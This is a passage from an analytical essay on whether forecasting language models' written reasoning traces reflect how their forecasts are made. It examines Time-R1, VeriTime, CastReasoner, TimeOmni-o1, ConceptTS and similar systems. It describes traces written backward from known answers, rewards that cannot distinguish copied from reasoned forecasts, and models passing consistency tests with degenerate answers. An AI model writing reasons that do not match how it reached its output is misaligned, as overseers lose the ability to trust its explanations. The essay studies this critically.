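Training partly determines what a forecaster writes in its trace and how much it relies on that trace. Developers usually train such models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, each with a trace and an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Time-R1, the model whose traces Zhou and colleagues swapped and reversed, went through both stages.

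### Time-R1's recipe

Zhou and colleagues made the example responses with DeepSeek-R1:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads histories from the training data and writes traces and forecasts.
2. For each history, the researchers keep the forecast with the lowest squared error, along with its trace.
3. DeepSeek-R1 receives that trace and the true future values, and rewrites the trace so that it leads to those values.
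4. The researchers join the rewritten trace to the true values, which become the example's answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, then trained for one pass over 3,000 of these examples. The second stage used a weighted sum of several rewards.

| Component | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 0 if the response has valid tags around the trace and the answer, −1 otherwise |
| Length | 0.1 × min(1, number of values forecast / number required) |
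| Squared error | 2 / (1 + e^(2 × MSE)), with the MSE taken on normalised values |
| Trend and seasonality | The squared error of each component, converted to a bounded reward in a similar way |
| Turning points | 0.2 × share of true peaks matched + 0.2 × share of true troughs matched |

The squared-error reward is 1 for a perfect forecast and approaches 0 as the error grows. Suppose the software divides the squared errors for the original shop series by the variance of its history, which is 129. The third year's true values are 108, 128, 98 and 118.

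| Forecast | Squared-error reward | Turning-point reward |
|---|---|---|
| 108, 128, 98, 118 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 104, 124, 94, 114 (last year repeated) | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| 107, 107, 107, 107 | 0.15 | 0 |

None of these rewards depends on whether the trace is true. A response could describe a yearly fall of 4, forecast 108, 128, 98 and 118, and still earn the maximum reward. Zhou and colleagues say their rewards cover logical consistency, but none of the formulas measures it.

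Copying last year's values also earns most of the reward. Zhou and colleagues recognise that copied and flat forecasts can score acceptably when the alternatives are mediocre, so their training method generates 48 responses per series, trains on 16 of them, and gives extra weight to those that score above average. This favours more accurate forecasts, but it can't distinguish a copied forecast from a reasoned one with the same error.

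### Reasoning written from a known answer

The third step of the recipe teaches the model to imitate reasoning that was written to reach a known outcome. Suppose a rival closes just after the shop's first two years, and third-year sales jump to 158, 178, 148 and 168. Nothing in the sales history points to a jump, but a trace that has to end in these values must still include a reason for them, perhaps "strong recent momentum". Smaller surprises are common in real series, so a trace that ends in the exact future values will usually present some noise as predictable.

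These example traces also fail the disclosure requirement, because the true values in DeepSeek-R1's prompt determined each one's conclusion. Their descriptions of the history may still be accurate, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the first version without seeing those values and may have changed only the last few steps. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the rewriting changed the traces.

Their results show that the examples alone helped little. The table gives the mean squared error on the three datasets from the trace experiment.

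| Model | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, without further training | 6.71 | 7.01 | 4,047 |
| Time-R1, imitation only | 13.22 | 12.59 | 3,424 |
| Time-R1, reinforcement only | 6.36 | 6.37 | 1,633 |
| Time-R1, both stages | 5.88 | 5.67 | 1,354 |

On the two electricity datasets, the imitation-only model's error was almost twice that of DeepSeek-R1, which had written the examples. A 7-billion-parameter model might have done badly after 3,000 examples of any kind, so this doesn't prove that backward reasoning caused the error. But reinforcement without any examples came within 8% to 21% of the full recipe. In a case study, Zhou and colleagues found that the reinforcement-only traces were hard to read, while the imitation-only traces copied the form of reasoning with flawed logic. The examples may therefore have improved the plausibility of the traces more than the accuracy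 of the forecasts.

Researchers often give people or models the correct answer and ask them to explain it. *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to a 2018 study that collected human explanations of known labels, and to STaR (2022), in which a model writes reasons for correct answers and then trains on them. The paper's system, RationaleTS, puts such reasons in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-5 gets a chart and the true outcome, such as whether the S&P 500 rose by more than 1% the next day, and lists observations and what they imply. For a new chart, the system retrieves the lists from five similar cases, without the outcomes, and gives them to GPT-4o-mini, which then reasons and predicts.

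On the stock task, GPT-4o-mini achieved an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 69.8 with these lists, compared with 62.5 with ordinary examples. Liu and colleagues call the lists guides to reasoning rather than post-hoc explanations. But GPT-5 had access to the outcome that each list supports, so GPT-4o-mini could infer the outcomes of the five similar cases and predict the most common one. Adding the outcomes explicitly lowered the score to 64.9, which counts against this explanation. Using randomly chosen lists instead lowered it to 57.1, which fits either explanation.

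In *BrainCoT*, Gui, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize training on reasons written by language models, whether or not the writer saw the answer, because such reasons are hard to verify and may include plausible claims with little support in the data. BrainCoT classifies brain recordings, for example by stage of sleep. To make its training traces, software calculates features of each recording, such as the share of its power in a frequency band, ranks them from low to high, and inserts them into a template. Features that are informative across the whole dataset appear more often, but a recording's own label does not determine the content of its trace.

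The same method would work for the shop, since software can calculate the yearly rise of 4 and write it into a training example. But the method guarantees grounding only in the training text. After training, BrainCoT writes the features without the software's calculations, so it can get them wrong.

### Reinforcement on answers alone

A defender of Time-R1's recipe could argue that the examples are only a starting point. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its traces without seeing the outcome, and each update changes the probability of the whole response, including the trace. If some traces lead to better forecasts, they become more common. The model could therefore begin by imitating the examples and later learn to write traces that improve its forecasts.

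This argument works only to the extent that the forecast depends on the trace. Suppose half of a model's traces for the shop give a yearly rise of 4, which is correct, and the other half give 10. If the forecasts follow the traces, the squared-error reward is 1 for the first group and 0.73 for the second, so training favours the true statement. If the model adds 4 regardless of the trace, both groups get a reward of 1 and training favours neither. Training could even favour a false statement, because a model that habitually adds twice the rise it has written would get the highest reward by writing 2.

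Time-R1's larger errors with swapped and reversed traces suggest some dependence on the trace, so the defence may be partly right in its case. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, provides more direct evidence from arithmetic. The study compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. The first had finished supervised fine-tuning, the second had also trained on preferences between responses, and the third had added reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Each version added numbers of up to six digits. In 47 + 38, for example, 7 and 8 make 15, so a 1 carries to the tens column. Because these carries are known in advance, Dalton could look for them in both the text and the activations.

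Dalton gave each version traces written by the others and asked for the sum. Every version was most accurate with the third version's traces, and all three did about equally well with the same trace. Probes read the carries from the activations about as accurately before reinforcement as after it. Training therefore seems to have improved what the model writes more than how well it uses a trace. A simpler possible explanation is that the third version's traces were more often correct and each version copied the result from them, since a written addition can contain nearly the whole answer.

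Dalton also blocked the model's attention to individual parts of its trace. Blocking statements about carries changed the later predictions more in the second and third versions than in the first. But the second version's traces brought no comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can become more sensitive to its written reasoning without reasoning better. Dalton does not test faithfulness directly. Attempts to change the carries inside the network mostly failed, and the best method produced the expected answer in only 12.5% of 64 cases, so it is unclear whether the model uses the carries that the probes found.

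For time series, the closest evidence comes from two systems whose reinforcement rewards cover only the answer and its format. Parker, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Time Series Analysis Using Reinforcement Learning*, built COUNTS from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with special tokens for stretches of a series. Its forecasting reward is 2 − SMAPE, where SMAPE is the average of

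2|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

over the true values y and the forecasts ŷ. On Context-is-Key, the benchmark with written context, the error was 68.7% before any training on that benchmark, 61.7% with supervised fine-tuning on it, and 54.5% with reinforcement.

Parker and colleagues credit the difference between the last two figures to explicit reasoning. But reinforcement learning used the error measure, SMAPE, as the reward, while supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct tokens, so a model that wrote no trace might also have gained from reinforcement. They didn't train one for comparison. MASE, which was not part of the reward, improved by a similar proportion, so the gain isn't limited to SMAPE. The study didn't measure faithfulness.

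TimeThink (Regmi, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about time series and does not forecast. Its example traces come from a program that calculates facts about a series and combines them. For the question of whether the shop sold more on average in the first year than in the second, the trace would give the two averages, 105 and 109, and compare them. Unlike Time-R1's examples, such a trace actually derives the answer.

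Regmi and colleagues divided types of multi-step question into three groups. They provided example traces for the first group, rewards but no examples for the second, and no training for the third.

| Training for the question type | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and rewards | 0.696 | 0.731 |
| Rewards only | 0.532 | 0.733 |
| None | 0.533 | 0.629 |

This is good evidence for part of the defence, because the model improved most where it had no reasoning to imitate. Extra practice accounts for some of the improvement. In a controlled comparison with 10,000 additional prompts, reinforcement raised the rewards-only score from 0.528 to 0.597, while further fine-tuning on the model's own successful responses raised it to 0.567. These scores also measure answers, so the experiments don't show whether the model's written reasoning improved or whether the model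 learned to combine the facts in its activations, with the trace contributing little.

### Rewards for the reasoning itself

When training rewards the steps of a trace as well as the answer, the result depends on what the reward compares the steps with. *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriTime, which divides a trace into six steps: identify the task, list the key patterns, examine the relevant parts of the series, give a first answer, reconsider it, and summarise. The labels for the steps come mostly from DeepSeek-R1's traces on questions it answered correctly. A response can earn up to 11 points, plus smaller rewards for format and length.

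| What the software checks | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| The stated task resembles the label | 1 |
| The listed patterns resemble the labels | 2 |
| The first answer is correct | 2 |
| The answer after reconsideration is correct | 1 |
| The final answer is correct | 5 |

Eight of the 11 points therefore depend on the answer. The pattern reward uses approximate text matching, so a model can earn it by naming a trend without measuring it correctly. The step that examines the series is deliberately left unrewarded so that the model is free to explore. False statements about the data would be most likely to appear in this step.

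VeriTime still raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 41.0% to 82.9% across three types of question about simulated scenarios. Removing the pattern reward reduced accuracy by an average of 18.9%, so naming the right patterns, or at least being trained to name them, probably helped. The main experiments include no forecasting and don't test whether the answers depend on the steps. What appears to be an earlier version of Time-R1 scored 51.7% on the same questions, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from, scored 66.8%. Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts evidently doesn't guarantee that it gets better at answering questions about a series, and may make it worse.

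Unlike VeriTime, CastReasoner is a forecaster. *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Four larger models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reasoned about each series without seeing its future values. The researchers then selected traces by accuracy and by how easily the smaller model could learn from them. This selection can still keep a trace whose forecast was accurate by luck, but the researchers did not rewrite the reasoning to fit the outcome.

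One of the five rewards used in reinforcement learning scores the reasoning. It converts the trace into a vector that summarises its meaning, then measures how similar it is to traces from the larger models whose forecasts improved on Chronos-2's. A response receives this reward only if its forecast is at least as good as Chronos-2's. The reward does not check the evidence in the trace against the data, although the paper's title includes the term "evidence-grounded". In the shop example, "sales rose by 4" and "sales rose by 14" would probably have very similar vectors.

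CastReasoner had the lowest errors on all eight datasets in the study. Removing the reasoning reward from a 4-billion-parameter version raised its absolute error by 4% to 6% on three of the datasets, while removing the accuracy reward raised it by 63% to 85%. Gao and colleagues also changed this version's traces to test whether they causally affected its forecasts. The table includes Chronos-2's error because CastReasoner starts from Chronos-2's forecast.

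| Dataset | Chronos-2 | Original trace | No trace | Corrupted trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity load | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| Wind power | 0.711 | 0.439 | 0.453 | 0.474 |
| Air quality | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.143 | 0.166 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its reasoning, and its higher errors with altered traces support this. But without a trace, the model kept 58% of its improvement over Chronos-2 on electricity load, 77% on air quality and 95% on wind power. Even with a corrupted trace, it beat Chronos-2 on all three datasets. It can therefore make much of its correction directly from the weather and other context in the prompt. As with Time-R1, we can't tell from the errors whether the forecasts moved in the direction of the altered reasons, and the tests don't cover disclosure.

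A reward for faithfulness would have to compare the trace with the model's behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose such rewards under the name of self-consistency, here meaning agreement between a model's responses to related inputs. For a reasoning trace, the procedure is to find the factors that the trace presents as decisive, change them in the prompt, and check whether the new answer changes as the trace implies. Training would then maximise

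L + λ × (average of φ),

where L is the ordinary training objective, φ is 0 for a consistent pair of responses and −1 for an inconsistent pair, and λ sets the weight of consistency.

Suppose a model forecasts 108, 128, 98, 118 for the shop and gives the yearly rise as its reason. The software changes the second year to 110, 130, 100, 120, which makes the rise 10. A model that applies its stated rule forecasts 120, 140, 110, 130 and scores 0. A model that repeats the latest year forecasts 110, 130, 100, 120 and scores −1. Time-R1's rewards could not distinguish these two models, because they never compare two inputs.

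A model could pass the test even if its trace omits something that affected the forecast. It might have recalled 108 from its training data for the original series and applied the stated rule only to the altered series, which was not in that data. Detecting this would require changing things the trace leaves out, such as the dataset's name, and checking whether the forecast stays the same.

Pres and colleagues also warn of degenerate solutions, in which a model passes the consistency test with unhelpful answers. For example, a forecaster could always predict the historical average and state that rule in its trace. Its answers would be perfectly consistent but often inaccurate, so they would combine consistency with ordinary rewards.

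Training could also fix a mismatch between the reasoning a model writes and the way it forecasts by changing either one. A model that copies last year's values but writes about a trend could start to use the trend, or it could start to write that it is copying. The second change would not improve the forecasts, but the shop owner would learn much more about how the model made them.

Pres and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to reason more faithfully, but they report no training results of their own, and nobody appears to have trained a forecaster this way. Forecasting would be convenient for trying it, because software can change a trend by an exact amount or remove a seasonal pattern, and can calculate the forecast that a stated rule implies.

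## Forecasters built so that the numbers depend on the stated reasons

Developers can have one component write a plan and another turn it into numbers, instead of training a language model to use its own trace. If the second component receives only the plan and the data, editing the plan should change the forecast predictably. For the shop, a language model could write the rule "last year's value plus 4" and a short program could apply it, giving 108, 128, 98, 118. Changing the 4 to 10 would give 114, 134, 104, 124 every time.

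The second component may receive other information or follow the plan only loosely. TFRBench used a second language model as this component, and some of that model's forecasts contradicted their plans.

### TimeOmni-o1

The system in *TimeOmni-o1*, a paper from November 2026, joins the foundation model Chronos-2 to a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B. It forecasts as follows:

1. Chronos-2 encodes the history, and a small network compresses the result into vectors that Qwen can read.
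2. Qwen reads these vectors along with some background and the description of an event, such as a weather report or a public holiday.
3. Qwen writes a reasoning trace that ends in an instruction. The instruction states when the event should affect the series, and the direction, shape and relative size of the effect.
4. Another small network compresses Qwen's internal activations into 16 vectors.
5. Chronos-2 takes in these vectors at every stage of its own computation and produces the forecast.

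The paper measures error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates a whole range of predicted values and is lower for better forecasts. Across five domains, the combined system averaged 0.116. Chronos-2 scored 0.129 after fine-tuning on the same series without the text, and Qwen scored 0.308 when fine-tuned to write the numbers itself.

Reasoning lowered the average error by about 6% compared with a version trained without traces, which implies an error of about 0.123 for that version. So a little under half of the improvement over Chronos-2 came without any written reasons. Some design choices affected the error much more than the traces did. When the researchers fed Qwen's vectors into only half of Chronos-2's blocks, the error rose to between 0.133 and 0.134, worse than Chronos-2 without text.

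One of the paper's cases shows how event text can change a forecast with or without a reasoning trace. Solar output in the German 50Hertz grid had peaked at 2,490 to 2,700 megawatts on three consecutive days. The weather report for the next day mentioned clouds and light rain, and the actual peak was 1,090 megawatts.

| Version | Forecast peak (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| TimeOmni-o1 | 1,144 |
| Trained without traces, same weather report | 820 |
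| TimeOmni-o1 with uninformative text | 2,414 |
| TimeOmni-o1 with another day's weather | 1,758 |

TimeOmni-o1's instruction specified a peak well below the usual level, and the forecast matched it. But the version without traces, given the same report, also lowered its peak, though by too much.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how well each trace matched the system's own forecast, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26, compared with 2.53 when they paired forecasts with traces from other samples. A 3 means that the broad direction is right but a detail is clearly wrong, so the traces agree with the forecasts only moderately well. The system did much better on questions with text answers, where the average was 4.72 for its own traces and 1.45 for traces from other samples. The gap may be smaller for forecasts partly because many series look alike, so a trace about one cloudy day can fit the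 forecast for another fairly well.

### Editing the stated magnitude

A judge's score measures consistency, so the researchers tested causal dependence separately. In each instruction, they replaced the sentence giving the size of the effect with five alternatives, which ranged from a peak at "only a small fraction" of the usual high level to one well above it. They kept the history, the event description and the rest of the trace the same.

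The forecast peak was higher with the largest stated magnitude than with the smallest in 97.0% of samples, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rank correlation between the five stated magnitudes and the five peaks averaged 0.74. With five values, moving one peak two places out of order gives a correlation of 0.7, so the peaks were mostly in the right order.

This test gives better evidence of causal dependence than the tests on Time-R1 and CastReasoner because it measures whether the forecast moves in the direction the edited words indicate, as well as whether its error grows. The paper's conclusion that the forecaster uses the instruction is justified.

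The two figures don't show how far the forecast moves. For the shop, peaks of 122, 123, 124, 125 and 126 would score perfectly on both, even though a "small fraction" of the usual high should be far below 122. The test also covers only the stated magnitude, so it doesn't show whether the forecast would respond to a different direction, timing or cause, such as fog instead of rain.

The researchers made these edits in reference text by Claude Sonnet 4.6, not in Qwen's own traces. Claude's traces and instructions also served as examples for Qwen's training. Claude had seen the future values when it wrote them, so it wrote the reasons to fit a known outcome, as with Time-R1's examples. In one sample, a company announces its quarterly payout to investors while its share price is flat. According to the trace, this is good news and the price will therefore reach or pass its earlier highs, but a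 payout announcement is weak grounds for such a specific prediction.

Two human reviewers passed 97.7% of the forecasting traces they checked, but they could see the future values. They judged whether the conclusion matched the outcome and whether the link to the event was plausible, so they were unlikely to catch reasoning that relied on hindsight.

Hindsight may also have strengthened the forecaster's response to the instruction. During most of its training, the stated magnitude was written with knowledge of the outcome, so it was worth following. In use, Qwen has to predict the magnitude. The researchers reduced this mismatch by gradually introducing Qwen's own text, up to 30% of training batches, but the forecaster may still rely on the instruction more than its accuracy justifies.

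### How information gets around the words

The 16 vectors that reach Chronos-2 summarise Qwen's activations over the encoded series, the event description and the trace. Chronos-2 can therefore use "light rain" from the event description even if the trace never mentions rain. If Qwen has memorised what happened to a well-known series, that information could reach the forecast the same way.

Passing on only the trace's activations would not close this route, because a language model's activations at each word also carry information from earlier text. A stricter version would have a fresh copy of Qwen read only the instruction, and pass only that copy's activations to Chronos-2.

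*ChronoSteer* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower channel. A language model reads the text and a foundation model's initial forecast, then writes an instruction for revising the forecast. Software replaces this instruction with the most similar of nine fixed ones, such as "Increase Trend", "Elevate Peaks" or "Keep Unchanged". Only the fixed instruction reaches the forecaster. A choice among nine options carries at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of information, far too little for the language model to pass on a remembered series in any detail.

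ChronoSteer improved accuracy by 25.8% over the same foundation model without text, on 300 samples of energy, traffic and weather data. A reader can see which instruction the forecaster received, but not why "Elevate Peaks" raised the peaks by 5% rather than 20%, because the forecaster learns the size of each change from data. The language model can also choose the wrong instruction. In a pilot, experts judged that only about 68% of a language model's instructions had the right direction, even though the model had been shown both the initial forecast and the true values.

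The nine instructions also do not cover every plan. None of them simply adds a fixed amount to every value in a series, so a language model that correctly predicted that a rival's closure would add 30 to every quarter could not specify that change precisely.

### Planners and tools

In the planner tested by Nguyen and colleagues, all the forecast values come from Chronos or TimesFM, which generates eight continuations for each stretch of the forecast. The language model uses the accompanying text to rank these continuations, and it scores complete forecasts from 0 to 9. A search procedure then uses the scores to select which continuations to explore further.

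On Context-is-Key, the planner with Qwen2.5-7B lowered TimesFM's error from 0.254 to 0.245. The same language model had an error of 0.220 when it reasoned and wrote the numbers itself, so the restriction reduced accuracy in this case. With the other three language models, the planner was more accurate than direct prompting. Irrelevant sentences changed the planner's error by only about 2%, compared with 29% for the reasoning prompt. The planner needed about 105 language-model calls per forecast, which took between one and a half and two minutes.

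A reader can inspect every candidate, including the rejected ones, along with its rank and score. But nothing explains why the foundation model proposed them, and the language model's short analysis before each score is itself a reasoning trace that may not be faithful. With TimesFM, the scores had little relation to the forecasts' errors. The plan also can't go beyond the candidates. If Chronos never proposes a jump of 50 for the shop, the plan can't include one, even if the rival's closure is a good reason to expect it.

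Other systems let the language model call statistical tools by name. The survey of agents by Chen and colleagues describes this as a common design, in which the model plans and the tools compute. One of its examples, TimeSeriesScientist, logs its diagnostics, validation results and settings. Anyone with such a log can rerun the tools and check their outputs.

The log may not cover the final numbers, though. *CastFSR* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that selects one diagnostic tool and then one of five forecasters, including ARIMA and Chronos-2. The language model then rewrites the forecaster's numbers, with no limit on the size of its changes. If the forecaster gave 104, 124, 94, 114 for the shop and the agent answered 108, 128, 98, 118, a reader would know that the language model had added 4 to each quarter, but would be as unsure as with any other language model whether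 it did so for the reason in its trace. The forecaster's own numbers are also easier to explain if they come from ARIMA, a formula with a few estimated coefficients, than if they come from Chronos-2, a large network.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a related system for event forecasts that produces a structured report of how an agent constructed its forecast. The paper cautions that the report does not guarantee correctness or remove bias from the agent's probability judgements.

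### Forecasts through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether certain named conditions hold, then predicts from those estimates. *ConceptTS* (2026) describes one that Jiang, Chen and Liu built for fine-particle pollution in Beijing. A language model proposes the conditions, such as "is_calm_block" for a period of low wind, and writes code that labels each training example. The language model is not used after that.

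For each concept, a network estimates a probability p that the condition holds. The part of the network that produces the forecast, called the decoder, then receives the vector

p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻,

where e⁺ and e⁻ are learned vectors for "present" and "absent" that stay the same for every input. The data can therefore influence this vector only through p.

The probabilities alone were not enough for the most accurate forecasts, so Jiang and colleagues added a second channel that carries other information from the data to the decoder. Training penalizes the model for using this channel. The table gives the average error in micrograms per cubic metre.

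| Penalty on the second channel | Full model | Concepts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The paper's claim of competitive accuracy is based on the first row, where the error of XGBoost, a tree-based method, was 12.34. But in that version the concepts explain the forecast poorly, because removing the second channel more than doubles the error. Making the forecast depend almost entirely on the concepts raises the error by 21%, from 12.71 to 15.35.

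All these versions also received the actual weather and the levels of other pollutants during the forecast period. Without that information, the error was 55.59, which was still within 5% of the best method tested.

To check that the decoder uses the concepts, Jiang and colleagues removed the second channel and changed the concept probabilities. Replacing these probabilities with the opposite of the true labels raised the error from 15.37 to 99.66. The decoder therefore depends heavily on them, but reversing every concept at once creates combinations that were absent from its training data. A test that changed one concept at a time was more informative. In two examples, raising the probability of calm air from 0 to 1 increased the forecast pollution, as expected when wind is not dispersing it.

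Replacing the estimated probabilities with the true labels raised the error to 23.33, though it should have lowered it if each probability meant only what its name suggests. Jiang and colleagues explain that the probabilities also express degree, such as "somewhat cold" or "very cold". That is plausible, but the probabilities might also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem known as concept leakage. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) identifies a separately trained concept predictor as one possible source of leakage, and avoids it by matching the data directly to learned patterns.

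ConceptTS was worst at detecting many of the trends that reasoning traces often discuss. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 1.0 for whether the recent past was cold but only 0.60 for whether the forecast period was warming, though it scored 0.99 for rising pollution in the history. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak scores to the labelling code, which used summary statistics that describe the shape of a series poorly.

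They also found a bypass in an earlier forecaster, ProtoTS, which combines typical forecast curves according to how well each one matches the input. In their runs, the average match scores for the 12 main curves all stayed close to 1/12, so the scores revealed almost nothing about the forecast. Separate multipliers, which the network calculated directly from its activations, carried most of the information about the input.

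### Rules written as code

A program can show every step from the data to the forecast. Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues tried this in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026). A language model forecasts past series, and a second model compares the forecasts with the actual outcomes and writes general advice. The system keeps new advice only if it reduces the error on a fresh batch of series.

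Putting about 900 words of this advice in the prompt lowered the MASE of Llama-3.3-70B from 1.043 to 0.776, compared with 0.898 for the best foundation model. But a language model can ignore advice in its prompt. In an extension, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a separately developed set of advice into a program, which scored 0.807. The difference from 0.776 is within one standard error, so using code reduced accuracy little or not at all here.

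One rule from the prompt version, for weekly search interest, is close to what the shop needs. With quarters in place of weeks, it works as follows:

1. Divide the average of the latest year by that of the year before: 109/105 = 1.038.
2. Keep 60% of the growth: 1 + 0.6 × 0.038 = 1.023.
3. Multiply last year's values by this figure: 106.4, 126.8, 96.1, 116.6.
4. Take 70% of each result and add 30% of the recent average, 109: 107.2, 121.5, 100.0, 114.3.

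Anyone can check this arithmetic and see that step 4 is why the second-quarter forecast is well below 128. The advice includes a reason for this step, which is to guard against a seasonal pattern arriving early or late, but no reason for setting the share at 70% rather than 80%. The system tested each set of advice as a whole, not its individual numbers.

Written rules also make some mistakes easier to find. While revising the advice for the program, the language model identified an earlier rule that had counted the seasonal effect twice. The corrected program had the lowest error of any method on search data, at 1.042.

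The program is not fully transparent, because it can call TabPFN, a foundation model, and gives it up to 65% of the weight for smooth daily commodity prices. A final language-model step can also override the program's forecast, although the advice records no changes in the measured cases. Xu and colleagues caution more generally that forecasting programs written by agents may fail on unfamiliar data even when their code can be inspected.

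For the shop, the rule "last year's value plus 4" needs no foundation model or final review. A reader can confirm that every quarter rose by 4, reproduce the forecast exactly, and know that nothing else entered the calculation. Writing the rule as code also shows whether 4 is a fixed number or the latest yearly rise, which matters after a regime change.

The program can't show why the language model chose to add 4 instead of repeating last year's values, since a trend and a one-time step fit the two years equally well. The model might have weighed the evidence, followed a habit of extending every rise, or remembered that the next value was 108 and picked the rule that produces it. Any explanation it gives for the choice is another reasoning trace, which may also be unfaithful.

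But the choice of a rule is easier to study than 96 separate numbers. A tester could run the model many times with and without a note about the rival, or with the shop's name and dates removed, and count how often it writes each rule. If the model stopped adding 4 without those details, memory would be a likely explanation.
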